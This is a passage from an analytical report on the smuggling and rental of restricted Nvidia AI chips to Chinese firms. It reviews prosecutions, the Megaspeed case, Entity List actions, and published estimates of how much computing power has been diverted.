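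Cases involving insiders also weaken Nvidia's usual explanation for diversion. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). In the Supermicro case, the alleged front company was one step closer to Nvidia, a customer's customer. Raymond's company was licensed to sell Nvidia chips, and one of the Keelung defendants worked for Nvidia. These cases do not show that Nvidia's leaders knew about the smuggling, and American prosecutors have not accused the company or Huang of taking part.

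Paperwork checks failed for a more ordinary reason in the Hao Global, ALX and EarthMade cases. Customs officers see a huge number of declarations and can open only a few boxes, so a false description or a forwarder's address in Kuala Lumpur may not stand out, especially when the stated destination doesn't require a licence.

Payments could have been a better clue. Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, and the Florida defendants allegedly received $3.89 million. EarthMade got more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, even though shipping companies rarely need hundreds of AI servers. But a supplier usually sees only the front company's payments to it, not the money the front company gets from China. Banks can see more of these transfers, but they may not know that the goods are controlled chips.

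Officials physically intercepted some of the shipments. American agents stopped two of the four exports in the Florida case and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the Texas investigation. Taiwanese officials caught 56 of the 130 Keelung servers, or 43%. These figures cover only schemes that investigators discovered, so they don't measure the share of all smuggled chips that officials intercept.

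None of the American schemes seems to have depended on an outdated chip threshold. Sending any of these chips to China required a licence throughout, so revising the threshold every year would not have stopped the shipments. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, however, did not require a licence. A revision could have added that requirement, giving officials a chance to examine the buyer before the chips left. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done this if BIS had enforced it.

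### How long did it take to bring charges?

Hsu was arrested only seven months after the conduct he admitted began. At the other extreme, EarthMade's alleged shipments began at least 33 months before Lui's indictment and ended at least 21 months before it.

Officials may know about smuggling long before they make arrests. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that investigators had been working on the Supermicro case for more than a year. They may need that long to obtain bank records, get help from foreign police and find out who gave the orders. In the Florida case, investigators intercepted shipments before making arrests. Waiting can help investigators find more of the network, but if they can't intercept every shipment, more chips may reach China in the meantime.

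The public often learns of smuggling even later. Court papers in Hsu's case stayed sealed for about seven months after his arrest, so the first cases announced in a crackdown can involve conduct from a year or two earlier. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so more cases over conduct in 2023 and 2024 could still appear. Counting cases by year of indictment is therefore a poor way to measure recent smuggling.

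## How do data centres in third countries supply Chinese firms?

A data centre in Malaysia can supply a company in China by renting it servers over the internet, which was generally lawful before November 2026. The operator can also send some of its servers on to China without a licence, which has been illegal since 2022. News stories about Chinese companies "getting" Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia often don't make clear which of these happened.

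A physical count should reveal whether chips are missing from a data centre, but it won't reveal whether Chinese firms are renting them, because rented chips stay where the exporter said they would be. To detect rentals, investigators have to find out who the customers are. The distinction also matters for the argument that export controls atrophy without frequent updates, because sending chips to China breaks a rule that has existed for years, whereas most rentals broke no rule.

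Data centres in third countries can supply Chinese firms by renting chips to them or by sending servers to China. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, is the best-documented example of both. It rented chips to Alibaba, and prosecutors allege that servers went to China on its behalf.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. About five months after the first chip rule came out, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company, which Thairath Online says was controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. The Entity List notice still lists "7Road International" as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), though this may only be a former name.

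Megaspeed's ownership matters because of the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Server makers could supply it in Malaysia without a licence if it was independent of 7Road, but if a Chinese company still owned it, they needed a licence for every chip, including those that never left the data centre. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that American investigators have therefore been looking into who owns the company and where its chips are.

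Official records may not show who runs a company. Prosecutors allege that a person they call "Owner-1" kept a leadership role at Megaspeed after stepping down as managing director in November 2023 (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*).

In May 2026 Culper Research, an investment firm that profits when the shares it criticises fall, alleged that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary. The Financial Times later found that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Dubitsky (2026) describes both reports in *Nvidia*. Alibaba also rented Nvidia capacity from Megaspeed at many sites in Southeast Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator.

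The 2023 licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters and ownership. The loan alone would not have triggered it, because a lender is not a parent company. But a company that lends money towards servers and then rents them gets much of what an owner would get, which makes this a better example of atrophy than most smuggling cases.

### What did Megaspeed import?

The published figures for Megaspeed's hardware count different things.

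| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 |
| $7.5 billion | Blackwell chips only, in a later account |
| About 86,000 GPUs | Chips that Nvidia catalogued on site |
| At least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million | Imports into Malaysia in November 2025 |
| More than 1,000 servers | Purchases through a Japanese front company, as prosecutors allege |

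The chips Nvidia sells for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs). The first figure comes from customs records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. More than half of those 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, which are a generation newer than the H100 and H200 and were not legal to ship to China. The first two figures therefore overlap, and adding them would count many chips twice.

The later account implies a much larger business. At about $45,000 per GB300, $7.5 billion would buy roughly 167,000 chips, more than the entire earlier count. This is only a rough conversion because prices vary between Blackwell models.

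The 17,544 GB300s shipped in a single month have as much arithmetic performance as about 40,000 H100s, because the GB300's TPP is at least as high as the B200's. A Chinese developer that rented all of them would have had about 20 times as much computing power as DeepSeek used to train the model underlying R1.

### Why are 50,000 missing chips not proof of smuggling?

The customs records list 136,000 GPUs, about 50,000 more than the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued. At the average import price of about $34,000, those 50,000 GPUs would be worth $1.7 billion. They may be in China, but the gap could also have several other causes.

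Some of the chips may have arrived after Nvidia finished counting. The customs figure runs to the end of November 2025, and the GB300s that arrived that month would account for 35% of the gap if Nvidia counted before November. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, so it had probably done at least part of the count by then.

Some of the missing chips may have been in storage, because data centres often receive servers before they have the power or cooling to run them. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found.

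Customs data can also overstate how much hardware a company has, because import records do not account for goods that were later moved or sold. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries could have recorded it as an import. Megaspeed could also have sold servers to another Malaysian-owned company, and such sales generally did not require a licence at the time.

There is even some doubt about what the gap measures. Stanciuc describes Nvidia's figure as a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. If that is right, the 50,000 chips are missing from Nvidia's sales records, not from Megaspeed's data centres. The gap would then show that Nvidia did not know how much its partners had sold to one of its largest customers in the region, but it would be little help in locating the chips.

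Other evidence casts doubt on the innocent explanations. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit, according to Forlini (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*. American officials who inspected a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024 reportedly found servers still sealed in their crates. Tom's Hardware considers this unusual and suggests that the servers might have been awaiting re-export. But they were still in Malaysia, and might instead have been waiting for a power connection.

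The 86,000 figure could also be too high if it included replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case. The best check would be to match the serial number of every chip sold to a server that someone has switched on.

In November 2026, a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, was reportedly at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025 as a sample. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), nobody has confirmed how it got to China. If the reports are right, the rack is much more direct evidence of diversion than a gap in customs data, though it involves 72 chips rather than 50,000.

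Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology. Nvidia said for a long time that it had found no evidence of diversion (Tom's Hardware). But in December 2026, Huang told senators that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. He was speaking generally and did not say how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

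### When did Nvidia cut Megaspeed off?

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice and Commerce departments gave the same month when they confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators it was July, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, said under oath that he ordered the block in October, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026).

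Nvidia's explanations for the decision differ as well. Huang attributed it to Megaspeed's refusal to open the boxes. According to a person familiar with an earlier call, Teter had told a White House official that Nvidia stopped doing business with the company because of bad publicity about one of its executives. Oddly, Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025, five months after imposing the ban, that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told it did not.

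If Nvidia imposed the ban in June, the 17,544 GB300s that arrived in November 2025 got through five months later. If it imposed the ban in October, the servers may already have been on their way.

Neither date would show that Nvidia knowingly broke its own ban, because operators such as Megaspeed normally buy from server makers. A no-sell list does little unless server makers follow it too, and they may hold chips bought months earlier. Nvidia also says that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, which is harder to explain.

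In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord, Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, replaced it with another cloud provider, Zenlayer, at a Malaysian site (Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026)). BIS listed Megaspeed seven months later. President Trump defended his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the delay by saying that Lutnick had been careful not to upset China, which supports the view that the delay was partly deliberate.

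### What did the Entity List action change?

Sellers now need a licence to supply Megaspeed and the six other listed companies with anything subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. The notice does not say that any diversion occurred.

Chris McGuire, a former official, questioned whether the notice would block sales of AI chips. Earlier listings often included a footnote extending the restrictions to foreign-made products that depend on American technology. This one did not, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its worldwide rule for advanced computing already covers those chips.

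BIS seems to be right about the best chips, such as GB300s, but that rule does not cover chips below the performance thresholds. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) describes this narrower gap. As with the H20, the gap matters more for running large models than for training them.

The listing can't recover the chips that Megaspeed already has. An operator with tens of thousands of working GPUs can keep renting them out for years, though it will have trouble replacing them. The new licence rule for data centres, which BIS issued four days before the listing, addresses rentals more directly.

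Two weeks later, prosecutors alleged that Sam Shao, whom they added as a defendant in the Supermicro case in December, financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. They also allege that Wally Liaw told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. Some contained Blackwell chips. Oreskovic writes that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. Nvidia, which prosecutors have not charged, says it is cooperating with the authorities.

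The alleged servers would not account for the whole gap. AI servers of this type usually contain eight GPUs, so 1,000 of them would hold about 8,000 GPUs, or 16% of the missing 50,000. The servers may not be part of the gap, since nobody has shown that they appear in the same customs records.

### Aivres and the Indonesian racks

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a supply chain in which every step appears to have been lawful. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owned about a third of Aivres. Aivres sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 of the chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for roughly $100 million. Indosat's customer for the computing power was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

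The Entity List covered Inspur but not Aivres. BIS's Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres even if it had stayed in force, because Inspur owned well under half of the company. Aivres sold the chips to Indosat, not to a Chinese company, and INF Tech never took possession of them.

An inspector in Indonesia would presumably have found all 32 racks in place. By that measure the controls on shipping succeeded, but they did not keep the computing power from INF Tech. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have done so either, though a licence requirement for exports to Indonesia or for remote access might have.

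### Moonshot in Thailand and in China

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, may have used rented chips abroad and illegal ones at home. In July 2026, a Trump administration official said that Moonshot had used GB300 servers in Thailand for its Kimi K3 model and also secretly owned GB300 servers, according to *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers and Tapped Thailand's GB300 Stash* (Saleem, 2026).

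Using the Thai servers was probably lawful under the export controls at the time, unless the supplier knew about a prohibited end use. But any sale of GB300s to a company based in China needed a licence, wherever the servers were. The official also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. That accusation concerns copying a model's abilities and would apply equally if Moonshot had used Chinese chips.

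In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that appear to show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight GPUs a server, the deal would cover 256 chips. If the documents are genuine, somebody probably smuggled the servers into China and rented them out. Chinese companies' rentals of Nvidia chips are therefore not always legal, and reports of them should include the chips' location.

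### Is it better to rent or to smuggle?

Before November 2026, a Chinese developer that wanted to train a large model was probably better off renting chips abroad than smuggling them in. Renting was usually legal, so the developer could sign an ordinary contract and use tens of thousands of chips in one place. The operator paid for the servers and could get repairs and spare parts. It also had to find the electricity, which is a serious problem for racks that use as much power as the GB300 NVL72. These racks each weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling, so smuggling enough of them to fill a data centre is much harder than smuggling a few boxes of H100s.

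Smuggled chips are worth more to a buyer that needs secrecy or permanent control. A military laboratory is unlikely to put sensitive data on a server in Johor, where the operator or a foreign government might be able to inspect it. Chinese companies also have reasons to keep their customers' data at home, and a chatbot with users in Beijing can respond slightly faster from a nearby data centre. Once a server is in China, American officials cannot easily switch it off or take it back.

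A tenant can lose its chips much more easily than an owner can. A lease can fall through, as one between Tencent and Oracle did, and the operator can then rent the same servers to somebody else. Nvidia has also asked cloud customers to limit their Chinese business. They have good reason to listen because they depend on Nvidia for their next order, but a supplier's request is much weaker than a licence requirement. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments and Test Thailand's Data Center* (2026) reports that Nvidia told server suppliers to halt shipments while it adapted to the rules BIS tightened in November 2026. The halt affects new data centres much more than chips that are already running.

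These differences help explain why people who want to slow China's AI development disagree about rentals. Nvidia considers renting to Chinese companies abroad part of a strategy to maintain American leadership in AI. Renting has an advantage over smuggling because the chips stay outside China and the United States can restrict access later, as with the November 2026 rule.

But the United States can only cut off future use. A developer that rents a cluster for three months can copy the finished model to China and keep it after the lease ends. The argument for allowing rentals is therefore stronger for running models, where the customer needs the chips every day, than for training them. The argument also depends on officials acting much faster than BIS did on rentals.

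## How many controlled chips have been diverted?

Nobody has counted the controlled chips inside China. Researchers have traced a few thousand through customs records, contracts and serial numbers, while estimates of the total from computer models are in the hundreds of thousands. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. These figures are meant to cover chips physically moved into China. They leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that Chinese-owned companies bought and kept in places such as Malaysia.

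### Chips that researchers have found in records

Traders sometimes describe restricted chips accurately on customs forms. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of one server with eight chips, so all 50 may have contained only about 400 chips. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), another investigative group, did a smaller search and found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. Some of these may be among C4ADS's 50.

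C4ADS also read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often as small items in much larger orders. The examples in its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) include four A100s for a state telecoms institute and a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. The university had not yet awarded that contract, so if C4ADS counted it, up to 12 of the 56 chips had not been bought.

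A contract for a chip inside China doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese buyers legally imported about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. Some of those may still be for sale. The same problem affects Costello (2026), an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen. The records name A800s and H800s, which were legal imports until October 2023, as well as A100s and H100s. H100s are better evidence of smuggling because Nvidia launched them after the controls took effect.

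The New York Times published a much larger count on 2 December 2026, in an article that The Straits Times carried as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The New York Times reporters read hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank, in which companies had pledged servers as security for loans. The filings gave serial numbers, which the reporters looked up on the websites of two server makers, Supermicro and Gigabyte. They identified nearly 400 servers in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells. At eight chips each, the nearly 400 servers would hold about 3,200 chips. The companies had ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, or to her family. Some of the H200s could have arrived legally after President Trump allowed sales in December 2025, but many of the filings date from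 before then.

Searches like these find only chips that someone recorded by name, so C4ADS considers its own totals almost certainly too low. Some smugglers reportedly relabeled their boxes as tea or toys, and a search for Nvidia's product names would miss those shipments.

### What sellers told reporters

Reporters have found much larger quantities by talking to chip sellers. In the Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals. They concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips went to China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025.

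The most popular chip was the B200. A rack of eight cost between $420,000 and $490,000 in China, about 50% more than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. If buyers had spent the whole $1 billion on these racks, they would have received 16,000 to 19,000 B200s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes they also bought older, cheaper chips, and estimates the total at about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, measured by peak arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e.

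Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun more than a year earlier. Allen told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, but that industry sources had described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In summer 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, and each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. One broker charged about $50,000 per H100. At that price, the eight networks would have supplied at least 16,000 chips in total.

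### Multiplying sellers by sales

To estimate the whole market, researchers must make assumptions about sellers whom no journalist has met. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain number and records the range of results.

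The estimate of the number of sellers starts from a Wall Street Journal report that about 70 were advertising restricted Nvidia chips in July 2024. The true number could plausibly have been half or double that, so the estimate uses a range of 38 to 150. It also assumes that each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average.

They also considered a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sent 40% to 99% of them to China. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the small sellers, a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5% chance that this whole picture was wrong.

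The median estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 17,000 to 770,000. The geometric midpoints of the ranges for sellers and sales are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, which gives about 117,000 chips a year. The chance of large cloud fronts presumably accounts for most of the gap between that figure and the median.

The figure for sales per seller is the weakest part of the calculation. Grunewald and Fist say that news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, or about 17 a month. They used that average as the bottom of their range, and the middle of the range is nearly eight times higher. With 75 sellers at 200 chips a year, the total would have been only 15,000.

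Choosing a higher estimate was reasonable because reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which together would make up more than 60% of a 15,000-chip market. But nobody knows how many sellers handle orders that large, and that number could change the total by a factor of several.

Grunewald and Fist also checked three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying these averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. This is only weak support for their model, because several brokers could have been advertising the same servers and some listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". They also expect that their model understates the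 difficulty of smuggling, because they focused on how it could succeed.

Their estimates have changed a great deal as journalists have reported more cases. In October 2023, their median forecast for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips. Their later median for the same year was 11 times higher.

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, adjusted for the H20 restriction, the arrival of Blackwell chips and the Financial Times report. The median estimate was 312,000 H100e for 2025 and 452,000 for both years together. The same simulation had given 240,000 for 2025 before the Supermicro charges of March 2026, so that single case raised the estimate by 30%.

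Zakaria counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. About a third of them seem to have been A100s, which are less than a third as fast as an H100. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e. Using this figure would reduce ChinaTalk's two-year total to about 415,000.

### Starting from known cases

In April 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that combines two methods. One counts chips that smugglers allegedly took out of the legitimate supply chain outside China. Epoch AI listed 12 sets of allegations from prosecutors and journalists, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

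Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. For example, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case went to China, as did anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then increased the total to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

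The other half starts with sellers inside China and follows the CNAS method. Epoch AI used the same range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider one, 20 to 200, for 2025. It allowed for larger volumes per seller while the H20 was restricted. Some companies probably arrange their own smuggling, so it assumed that sellers handled about 82% of the chips and scaled up the result. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

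Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the two halves should give about the same answer. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results from both halves, giving more weight to the half based on known cases. The combined median estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI compared its results with the two earlier estimates. The figures below are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

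| Estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000), including CNAS's 2024 figure | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
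| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the combined medians, which is normal for estimates with a small chance of a very large result. The three sources' estimates are closer for the number of chips than for computing power. Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024, and that about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells.

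The combined interval is probably too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either half because averaging usually pairs a low result from one half with a higher result from the other. That is reasonable if the two halves' errors are unrelated, but five cases appear in both halves, and both depend on the same small group of journalists. If those journalists have overestimated the trade, both halves will be too high.

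Epoch AI also says it is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. The half of its model based on known cases doesn't support this much confidence, since it gives a 5% chance of a total below 180,000.

### How much depends on the detection rate?

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to assume a detection rate, the share of all diversion that becomes known to authorities or journalists. The calculation is a division:

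Total diverted = credible allegations ÷ detection rate

If 130,000 H100e of the allegations are true, as Epoch AI's median total and median detection rate roughly imply, the estimated total depends entirely on the detection rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Total diverted (H100e) | Never detected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 1,170,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 | 390,000 |
| 80% | 162,500 | 32,500 |

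The highest total is eight times the lowest, although every row uses the same evidence. By comparison, if a fifth of the allegations were false, the middle total would fall only from 520,000 to 416,000.

Epoch AI's report gives a range for the rate of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote, with a median of about 25% in both. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate. In the example above, the total would be about 217,000 H100e at a 60% rate and 162,500 at 80%.

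The 25% detection rate is based partly on rates for other crimes. Epoch AI looked at rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and reasoned that chip smuggling is more like fraud than like drug smuggling. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they can use the company's records to uncover its earlier shipments. This is a sensible argument for a higher rate than for drug smuggling, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 15% or 50%.

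American officials could get a better estimate by comparing the serial numbers of the nearly 400 servers in the Chinese loan filings with those of the servers they already knew about. The share that matched would be a rough detection rate. It would probably overstate how much smuggling is detected in general, because the companies belonged to a network that investigators already suspected. A random sample of servers in China would be better, but it is hard to see how anyone outside China could get one.

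### Are there really three independent estimates?

The three estimates are much less independent than they look. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales in half of its model, and relied on many of the same reports from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and The Information. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro charges. Because of this overlap, their results are unlikely to differ widely. Epoch AI has also added its estimate to its public data on who owns the world's AI chips, so future researchers who use that data may repeat the same figures without realising it.

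Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000) account for 89% of the 282,000 H100e in alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list. Both are worst-case figures. The Supermicro figure includes everything the Southeast Asian buyer purchased, but prosecutors specifically traced only about a fifth of it, by value, to China. Counting only that fifth and leaving out Megaspeed would reduce the total to about 59,000 H100e.

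Even that smaller figure may be too high. Two more entries, which account for 15,600 of the 59,000, are worth $390 million together. That matches the value of the servers in the Singapore fraud case, and those servers may have gone no further than Malaysia.

However, some evidence supports Epoch AI's treatment of Supermicro. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to OBON, a Bangkok company. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors also say the buyer could not have used or stored so many servers. A large share therefore likely went elsewhere, though power figures alone can't show how many went to China.

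Megaspeed's share is also open to doubt, since Nvidia says it has now accounted for "substantially" all of the company's chips. Without Megaspeed, the list's total would fall to about 171,000 H100e. But Nvidia has an interest in being able to account for the chips, so Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed, from none to all of the 50,000, still seems fair.

### What has come out since April 2026?

No newer model of total smuggling seems to have replaced Epoch AI's, but journalists have reported one allegation nearly as large as its whole list. An investigation by The Information in November found that Alice Huang had helped move about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* says that most were H100s and H200s. The $7.5 billion works out to about $31,000 a chip, which fits those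 older chips better than the Blackwells that some accounts describe.

The figure comes from two people who know Huang. Grunewald says it is unclear how much of the figure overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) adds that the network also supplied computing power remotely, and that the account did not establish how many chips physically entered China.

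If all 240,000 chips were real, missing from Epoch AI's list and in China before the end of 2025, they would raise the credible allegations from about 130,000 to 370,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, the total would then be almost 1.5 million. But a new case raises the minimum amount of smuggling without by itself showing that more remains hidden. Epoch AI's total of 660,000 could just as well be about right and its detection rate too low, in which case authorities and journalists would now know about 56% of that total.

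### How do smuggled chips compare with China's other computing power?

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power China has from every source, up to about the end of 2025. It used companies' sales figures for legal imports, and mostly company reports and shipment estimates for Chinese chips. Remote access was the hardest to estimate because cloud companies don't disclose how much computing power Chinese customers use, so Zakaria ran another simulation based on known data centres and contracts.

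| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By this estimate, China smuggled in about as much computing power as it legally imported. If Epoch AI's 660,000 replaces ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling, smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power physically in China, with a range of 18% to 54% based on Epoch AI's interval.

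A companion article by ChinaTalk also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies needed to train and run their models. This agreement is weak evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of the total and either estimate could easily be wrong by more than that. The ChinaTalk estimate also relies on a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits.

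The table may put some diverted chips in the wrong row. Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies, but it obtained processors from TSMC through shell companies. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 million to 3 million of these processors, enough for most or all of the Huawei chips ChinaTalk counted. If those reports are right, much of China's "domestic" supply was made in Taiwan and obtained in breach of the controls, and none of the three smuggling estimates includes it.

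H100e figures are also a poor measure of what some chips can do. The H20s that China legally imported count as only about 224,000 H100e, though they are strong at inference. Smuggled chips may be less useful than their speed suggests because Nvidia doesn't service them. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that had worn out.

The table's breakdown of legal imports helps in judging the argument about infrequent revision. China got about 155,000 H100e from the A800s and H800s that Nvidia designed around the 2022 rule, before BIS closed that gap. By these estimates, smuggling provided three to four times as much, and remote access provided even more.

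Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That could be true for Nvidia even if Epoch AI is right, since 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But the same chips are a large part of China's much smaller supply.

Legal sales could soon matter more than either side of this argument suggests. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 under the new American policy. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people for its figure of 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong. An H200 counts as one H100e, so if Beijing lets those chips in, China will legally gain almost as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had supplied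 by the end of 2025.

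## Would enforcement data show whether evasion is growing?

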